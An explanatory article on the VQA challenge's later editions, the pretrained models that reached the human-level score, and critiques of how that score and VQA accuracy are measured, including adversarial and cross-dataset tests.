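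Adding MoVie's output directly to that of a smaller version of MCAN raised overall accuracy on the validation set only from 65.81% to 65.95%. The team then added two outputs during training, so that MCAN and MoVie each also had to answer the question alone. This raised overall accuracy to 66.72%, and accuracy on number questions rose from 46.71% to 50.45%.

MoVie helped stronger models less. It raised accuracy on number questions by 7.3 points for Pythia but by only 1.4 for the large MCAN with grid features, perhaps because MCAN's self-attention already did some of what MoVie does. The large MCAN's overall score on test-dev rose by 0.3 points, to 72.91%.

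The winning entry, by Nguyen and colleagues, scored 76.29% on test-standard and 76.36% on test-challenge. One of the two runners-up, a graph network by Dalu Guo, Chang Xu and Dacheng Tao, has a leaderboard score of 75.92%. Nguyen and colleagues credited MoVie with helping them win, and even 0.3 points could have mattered. Combining models probably accounted for most of the remaining 3.4-point difference between the single model and the winning entry.

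### 2021: pretraining on images and text

The other runner-up in 2020, a team from the Chinese company Alibaba, used a pretrained model, according to VQA's *Poster Spotlights* (2020). In 2021 an Alibaba team called AliceMind won the main track with 79.34% on test-standard, 3 points above the 2020 winner.

The organizers had fixed a small bug that made the scoring script process some answers inconsistently. According to VQA (2021), new scores could differ from old ones by about 0.1 points, far too little to explain the gain.

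MCAN had learned how words relate to image regions only from questions with known answers. A pretrained model first practices on other tasks that also require relating the two. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, described four such tasks, in a paper about a later and stronger version of Alibaba's system:

- Predict words that are missing from a sentence about an image, with the image as a clue.
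- Predict the properties of objects whose features are missing.
- Decide whether a sentence belongs to an image. In half of the examples it does not.
- Answer questions about images.

The network began with weights from a language model trained on text alone. After pretraining, the team trained it on the VQA questions for just three passes through the data. It chose from a list of 3,129 answers, the same number as the 2017 winner.

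Much of the pretraining data resembled the challenge's own. The pretraining used about 9 million pairs of images and sentences, plus 3 million captioned images from a different source. The 9 million pairs covered only 180,000 images, mainly from MS COCO and Visual Genome, and many of the sentences were questions from VQA v2.0 and similar datasets. The challenge's photographs also come from MS COCO, so some of the gain may reflect additional training on very similar pictures and questions.

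Single-model scores on test-standard roughly indicate how much each kind of improvement contributed. OSCAR is a pretrained model that uses region features, and its successor, VinVL, has a better object detector trained on four datasets.

| Single model | Main change | Test-standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 winner's model | – | 65.67% |
| MCAN | Self-attention and guided attention | 70.90% |
| Larger MCAN | Stronger image network, grid features | 72.71% |
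| OSCAR | Pretraining, with region features | 73.82% |
| VinVL | Better object detector | 76.60% |
| Alibaba's best single model | Three kinds of image features | 77.61% |

OSCAR scored 2.9 points higher than the first MCAN, and VinVL scored 2.8 points higher than OSCAR, so pretraining and better image features seem to have contributed about equally. These comparisons are not controlled, because the later models were also larger. But size explains only part of the difference, because a version of OSCAR with about a third as many weights still scored 73.44%.

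Yan and colleagues ran controlled tests of their own changes. One change multiplied the attention scores in each layer by two learned numbers, one for scores within the text or within the image and the other for scores between a word and an image feature. Each layer could then put more weight on either kind of comparison. This raised a single model's score on test-dev from 76.75% to 77.17%. Using regions, a grid and small square patches of the image together, instead of regions alone, raised it to 77.59%. A pretrained model that used only patches scored 71.61%, so pretraining did not make up for weak image features.

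In the same tests, Alibaba's region and grid models had almost the same overall score, but the region model scored 3.7 points higher on number questions. Nguyen and colleagues had argued the opposite, that regions were at a disadvantage in counting because they cover the image only sparsely. Their module may have made better use of the grid than Alibaba's network did, but grid features alone evidently don't make a model good at counting.

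The later version of Alibaba's system combined 46 of these models and reached 80.05% on test-dev, 2.5 points above the best single one. Ensembles had become less important than in 2017, when combining 30 networks added 4.7 points. One pretrained model could now beat the winning entry of 2020.

Between 2018 and 2021, the winner's score on test-standard rose from 51.59% to 65.36% on number questions, from 63.43% to 70.40% on "other" questions and from 87.82% to 93.28% on yes/no questions. Number questions still had the lowest score in 2021.

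Pretrained models also won the other two tracks in 2021. Team Mia won TextVQA with a pretrained model that reads and produces sequences of text (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Winner Team Mia at TextVQA Challenge 2021*). The Microsoft and Rochester team won TextCaps. According to Lu's *Towards models that can read and reason about scene text*, members of that team pretrained a model on 1.4 million images containing text and beat earlier methods on TextVQA by 8.3 points.

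### The organizers and an invited critic

Agrawal was one of the challenge's listed organizers in all three years. VQA (2019) lists her affiliation as Georgia Tech. Parikh gave the welcome and closing remarks at the 2019 workshop. Agrawal gave both in 2020, when she was at the AI company DeepMind, according to VQA's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog Workshop* (2020). She gave them again in 2021, when she was at the University of Montreal, the Montreal research institute Mila and DeepMind. Ayush Shrivastava of Georgia Tech presented the main track's results and announced its winners each year.

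The last two workshops took place online, with recorded talks and live panels. VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* (2021) lists an invited talk on "the limits of statistical learning" by Damien Teney, who had led the winning team in 2017 and later criticized the methods designed for VQA-CP. In the talk's title, Teney asked whether the field was "building a ladder to the moon", an image that suggests steady progress by a method that can never reach its goal.

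Teney made a similar argument in the abstract of a related talk, which appears in Let's Play Index's *Visual question answering & reasoning over vision & language*. A general solution to VQA would have to work well on data quite unlike its training data, and Teney argued that prevailing practices could not achieve this. The rising scores on VQA v2.0 are little evidence against this, because the training and test questions have similar distributions. One could reply that a model pretrained on enough varied data will seldom meet anything unfamiliar. Alibaba's win did not test that reply, because so much of Alibaba's pretraining data resembled the challenge's own.

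### The six editions

The 2016 score is not comparable with the later ones because the questions changed from VQA v1.0 to v2.0. The 2017 score is an estimate from the organizers' chart of year-to-year gains. For 2021 the table gives the test-standard score. Each of the three previous winners had test-standard and test-challenge scores within 0.2 points of each other.

| Year | Dataset | Winner | Test-challenge accuracy | Main technical change |
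|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | v1.0 | UC Berkeley and Sony | 66.9% (not comparable) | Compact bilinear pooling with attention |
| 2017 | v2.0 | Adelaide, Australian National University, Microsoft and Stanford | about 69% | Detected objects instead of a grid |
| 2018 | v2.0 | Facebook AI Research | 72.41% | Tuning and a more varied ensemble |
| 2019 | v2.0 | Hangzhou Dianzi University | 75.26% | Self-attention and guided attention |
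| 2020 | v2.0 | MoVie+GridFeat (mainly Facebook AI Research) | 76.36% | Grid features and a counting module |
| 2021 | v2.0 | Alibaba | 79.34% (test-standard) | Pretraining on images and text |

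## After June 2021: scores at the human level and what they measure

By August 2021, two months after the last challenge, a new version of Alibaba's system had scored 81.26% on test-standard, compared with 80.83% for people. IT Brief New Zealand's *Alibaba's AI model outperforms humans in global challenge* (2021) described this as the first time a machine had outperformed humans at the task.

Yan and colleagues reached that level by identifying the questions their system handled badly. They collected the questions for which its best answer had a confidence score below 0.1 and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into five groups by similarity. About half of the questions fell into three of the groups, one about clocks and two about writing, such as the words on a sign or the number on a train. The team then built one module for reading clocks and another for reading text.

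For questions about text in the image, character-recognition software transcribes the text and a language model picks the answer from the transcript, so the answer doesn't have to be on the main system's fixed list. For questions about clocks, a detector finds the clock face and a second network estimates the hour and the minute. The hour hand's position depends on the minute (at half past, it is halfway between two numbers), so training penalized the network when its two estimates were inconsistent.

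A small network sends each question either to one of these modules or to the main ensemble of 46 models. On test-dev, the text module raised the ensemble's score from 80.05%, which was below the human figure, to 81.00%, and the clock module raised it to 81.27%. These are the test-standard scores by answer type:

| | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.83% | 95.48% | 81.29% | 67.97% |
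| Alibaba's system | 81.26% | 93.55% | 72.01% | 72.67% |

People still scored higher on yes/no questions and much higher on number questions. Alibaba's overall lead came entirely from the "other" questions, which make up about half of the dataset.

### What the human figure measures

People score well below 100% largely because they word their answers differently, and the scoring rule credits only exact matches. In the original dataset, the ten annotators gave an average of 2.7 different answers per question, according to Agrawal and colleagues. People scored 96.4% on questions beginning "Is there", 43.6% on those beginning "Where" and 21.5% on those beginning "Why". They could see the picture, so the low score on "Why" questions presumably comes mostly from differences in wording.

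The VQA organizers averaged machine scores over sets of nine annotators, which suggests that they scored each person's answer against the other nine. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which used data from the organizers, refers readers to the same rule for details of human accuracy.

Suppose seven people call a wall "white", two call it "tan" and one calls it "beige". Each person who answered "white" matches six others and gets full marks. Each person who answered "tan" matches one other and gets a third of a mark, and the person who answered "beige" gets nothing. The average human score is 77%. A system that answers "white" scores 100%, even if all three words describe the wall fairly.

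The human figure is the score of an average annotator, so a system can beat it by learning which answer most people would give. The training set contains 4.4 million human answers. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) calculated that a system limited to the usual 3,129 answers could in principle score 92.9% on the validation questions.

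The human score also depends on how one calculates it. If each person's own answer counted as a match, as it would under the rule for machines, the average in the example would be 85%. Yan and colleagues report a human score of 78.69% on the validation questions. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports 84.73% on a smaller set of validation questions. The difference in questions is unlikely to explain a gap of six points, so the two teams probably calculated the score differently. Alibaba's system scored 79.54% on the validation questions, which is between the two human scores.

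Human scores have been hard to establish on other datasets too. In *On the Human-level Performance of Visual Question Answering*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues repeated a human experiment on Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset, with only partial success. Their participants did much worse on "where", "when" and "how" questions, which the researchers attributed to flaws in the wrong answer options.

Wording probably does not explain all of Alibaba's lead. Yan and colleagues sorted 1,000 validation questions by the skills they required. On questions that called for specialized knowledge, such as the type of a dog or the brand of a motorcycle, the system scored 68% and people 60%, though some annotators were probably guessing. On questions that required reading text, the system scored only 52% even with the new module, while people scored 77%. The system could count up to about ten objects fairly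 well but often failed with larger numbers.

"Human level" on this test means a system agrees with a group of annotators about as often as one more annotator would. Such a system can still be much worse than people at particular skills.

### Scores since 2021

Scores on VQA v2.0 kept rising slowly. The highest in HyperAI's undated list of published results, *Visual Question Answering On Vqa V2 Test Dev*, are 84.3% for Google's PaLI and 84.19% for Microsoft's BEiT-3, both from 2022. These are about 3 points above Alibaba's result. The list may leave out newer models, but it includes seven systems between 81.9% and 84.3%, all above the human figure. Differences that small are weak evidence that one system answers questions better than another, especially when some of the remaining errors are only differences in wording.

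### Questions written to defeat a model

Sheng, Parikh and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, paid people to find questions that a strong system got wrong. The system was MoVie+MCAN, the design that won the 2020 challenge. Each worker looked at a photograph and typed questions about it, seeing the model's answer after each one, until the model got one wrong or the worker had asked ten.

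Two other workers then checked that the answer was wrong and that the question could be answered with the image but not without it. A third settled disagreements. Ten more people answered each question that passed. The dataset, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions, such as "How many cartoon drawings are present on the cat's tie?"

| System | VQA v2.0 (test-dev) | AdVQA (test) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78% | 91.18% |
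| The model that workers tried to defeat | 73.56% | 10.33% |
| Same design, trained separately | 71.36% | 26.64% |
| UNITER (large), a pretrained model | 73.57% | 26.94% |
| M4C, which can read text | 67.66% | 33.52% |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.47% | 26.9% |
| Most common answer for each answer type | – | 27.39% |

The 10.33% score means little because the team kept only questions that this model had failed. The other models' scores are more informative. UNITER scored 34 points higher than a text-only model on the ordinary questions but no higher on the new ones. M4C did best on the new questions, probably because many of them involve text in the image. People found the new questions easier than the ordinary ones, perhaps because they were more specific and left less room for different answers.

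The selection still makes the models look worse than they were, because models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same questions. Even when workers were trying to make the model fail, it answered many of their questions correctly. Before any selection, the model got 37.7% of the submitted questions wrong, while on ordinary questions it had lost about 26% of the available credit.

These models all scored lower on VQA v2.0 than the Alibaba system of August 2021, and today's models are far stronger still, so the scores do not show how a current model would do.

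### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Agrawal started and designed the 2022 study of a related problem and carried it out with colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere. They wanted to know whether models were learning to answer questions about images or only the patterns of one dataset. They trained separate copies of two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on each of four datasets and tested every copy on all four. The table gives the results for a version of ALBEF that generates open-ended answers. Bold marks the scores for training and testing on the same dataset.

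| Trained on | VQA v2.0 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2.0 | **72.1%** | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | **64.2%** | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | **44.6%** | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | **47.1%** |

Every model did worse on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. Models trained on VQA v2.0 transferred best, which suggests that the dataset is varied. But the model trained on VQA v2.0 correctly answered only a fifth of the questions in VizWiz, which come from blind people, the users Agrawal has given as a reason for creating the task. It scored so low partly because the photographs in VizWiz are poor and 28% of the questions can't be answered from the image.

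Part of the general drop came from answers that were rare or absent in the training data, but the gap remained when Agrawal and colleagues counted only questions whose answers were common in both datasets. They examined the failures and found that models relied on particular phrasings. In GQA, questions about dogs usually contain the word "animal", as in "What kind of animal", while Visual Genome has questions like "What is on the leash?" A ViLBERT model trained on GQA was 47 points less accurate on Visual Genome than on GQA for questions with the answer "dog". Language priors also remained a problem. A model sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing to protect his head.

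These results give modest support to more pretraining as a possible remedy. Pretraining on images and text helped in most of the cross-dataset tests. For the version of ALBEF in the table, pretraining on 4 million images typically added 4.9 points, but increasing that to 14 million added only another 0.6. On VQA-CP, where answer patterns differ between training and test, ALBEF scored 49.6% after the larger pretraining. That was 22.5 points below its score on ordinary questions, compared with a gap of 24.8 points without pretraining. Agrawal and colleagues noted that they had not tested models trained on billions of images, which could behave differently.

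### Correct answers marked wrong

Exact matching exaggerated the losses in these tests. A model trained on one dataset learns how that dataset's annotators phrase answers, for example whether they write "table" or "on table", so on another dataset it can score zero for a correct answer that is phrased differently. When Agrawal and colleagues had people judge ViLBERT's answers, its accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points. For most datasets, the increase was larger in the cross-dataset tests than in the ordinary ones, but the models still did worse on unfamiliar datasets.

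The human judgments also changed the ranking of two versions of ViLBERT. The version that chose from a fixed list of answers usually scored higher under exact matching, but the version that composed answers word by word scored higher on all four datasets when people did the marking. General-purpose models also compose their answers, so exact matching probably puts them at a disadvantage against specialized ones. The disadvantage is not always large. CuMo-7B, a general multimodal language model, scores 82.2% on HyperAI's list, 2 points below PaLI.

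Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, measured how often VQA accuracy disagrees with human judgment. They collected about 22,100 answers from four models on three datasets and had five people judge each one. For 16.3% of the answers, at least four of the five people said the answer was correct but VQA accuracy gave it less than half marks. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, occurred for only 1.7%. Both rates cover all three datasets, not just VQA v2.0, and one of the others has only a single reference answer per question, which makes a mismatch much more likely.

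They examined 400 of the wrongly rejected answers. In about a third, the question had several reasonable answers. Other common causes were too much or too little detail (28%) and synonyms (21%). In 8%, the human judges were wrong.

Their proposed replacement, LAVE, has a language model do the marking. The model receives the question, the annotators' answers and the answer to be marked, along with eight examples of good marking. It writes a short justification and then gives a rating $r$ of 1 for incorrect, 2 for ambiguous or incomplete, or 3 for correct. The score is

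$$s = \frac{r-1}{2}$$

which comes to 0, 0.5 or 1.

One photograph in VQA v2.0 shows a boat in a street, with the question "What is ironic about this photo?" The annotators' answers included "boat is out of water", "boat on dry land" and "no water". The model BLIP-2 answered "there is a boat on the street", which got a VQA accuracy of 0 because no annotator had used those exact words. LAVE gave the answer 1, with the justification that it captures the irony of a boat being on a street and not in the water.

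Mañas and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each scoring method with the human judgments. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put all the answers in the same order. The overall correlation was 0.60 for VQA accuracy and 0.69 for LAVE using GPT-3.5. Most of the improvement was on datasets other than VQA v2.0. For BLIP-2's answers to VQA v2.0 questions, the correlation rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, since ten reference answers already cover many of the likely wordings. With a single reference answer, it rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

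LAVE could also be too lenient. It accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" For one model whose answers were more often wrong, exact matching agreed with human judgments slightly better than LAVE did.

### Agrawal's recent statements

In the 2026 interview with Scallan, Agrawal said that performance on the VQA dataset had improved "by ~25% over the last 10 years" and called this very concrete evidence of progress. The figure is about right if it covers the whole period and means percentage points. The organizers' best model in 2015 scored 58.16% on v1.0, and PaLI later scored 84.3% on v2.0, the harder dataset, a gain of 26 points.

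The gain during the challenge was smaller. On v2.0, the 2016 winner's design scored 62.27% and the 2021 winner scored 79.34%, a difference of 17 points. That is a relative improvement of 27%, so "about 25%" is also a fair description of this gain.

Agrawal also told Scallan that models had now "mastered" basic perception skills. According to the abstract of one of her talks, published three months earlier by MS2Discovery (2025), models "still fail embarrassingly" at counting objects, understanding spatial relationships and representing different cultures.

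The two statements are compatible if basic perception means recognizing objects and their properties. Agrawal made roughly that distinction in *Advancing Multimodal Vision-Language Learning*, a set of slides from around 2024. The slides present VisMin, a test in which a model has to match each of two images with the right caption. The images differ in only one respect, such as whether a man is pouring red or white wine. Models did well when the difference was an object or a property, but badly when it was a number or a position. Larger models were no better at spatial relationships.

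But most people would consider counting a few objects or telling left from right to be basic perception, and the VQA dataset tested both from the beginning. Under that broader meaning, the statements do conflict, and "mastered" overstates what the models in these tests could do. The VisMin results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, because they come from models such as GPT-4V, which newer models have since far outperformed.

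### Questions about culture

Agrawal's group has applied the original dataset's method to cultural knowledge. For CulturalVQA, workers look at an image and write a question that someone from their own culture could answer easily but an outsider could not. The outsider takes the place of the smart robot in the 2015 instructions. Each question must still require the image, have a single correct answer, and avoid stereotypes. One question is what a Turkish bride-to-be adds to the groom-to-be's drink when he asks for her family's blessing, and the answer is salt.

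The group asks for precise answers, such as "naan" rather than "Indian bread". Finding annotators was difficult because most of those available online were from the United States and India. The team also recruited people through Masakhane, for African countries, and through universities in Montreal. A single human score like the one on the VQA leaderboard would make little sense for such questions, because the result depends on who answers them.

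### The Everingham Prize

Agrawal, Goyal, Shrivastava, Batra, Parikh and the other contributors received the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize in Hawaii at ICCV, a computer vision conference. A technical committee of the engineering association IEEE gives the prize for selfless contributions that significantly benefit others in the computer vision community.

The committee said it awarded the prize for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research". Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025) presents those words as praise for Agrawal in particular, but VQA's home page gives them as the reason for honoring the whole series.
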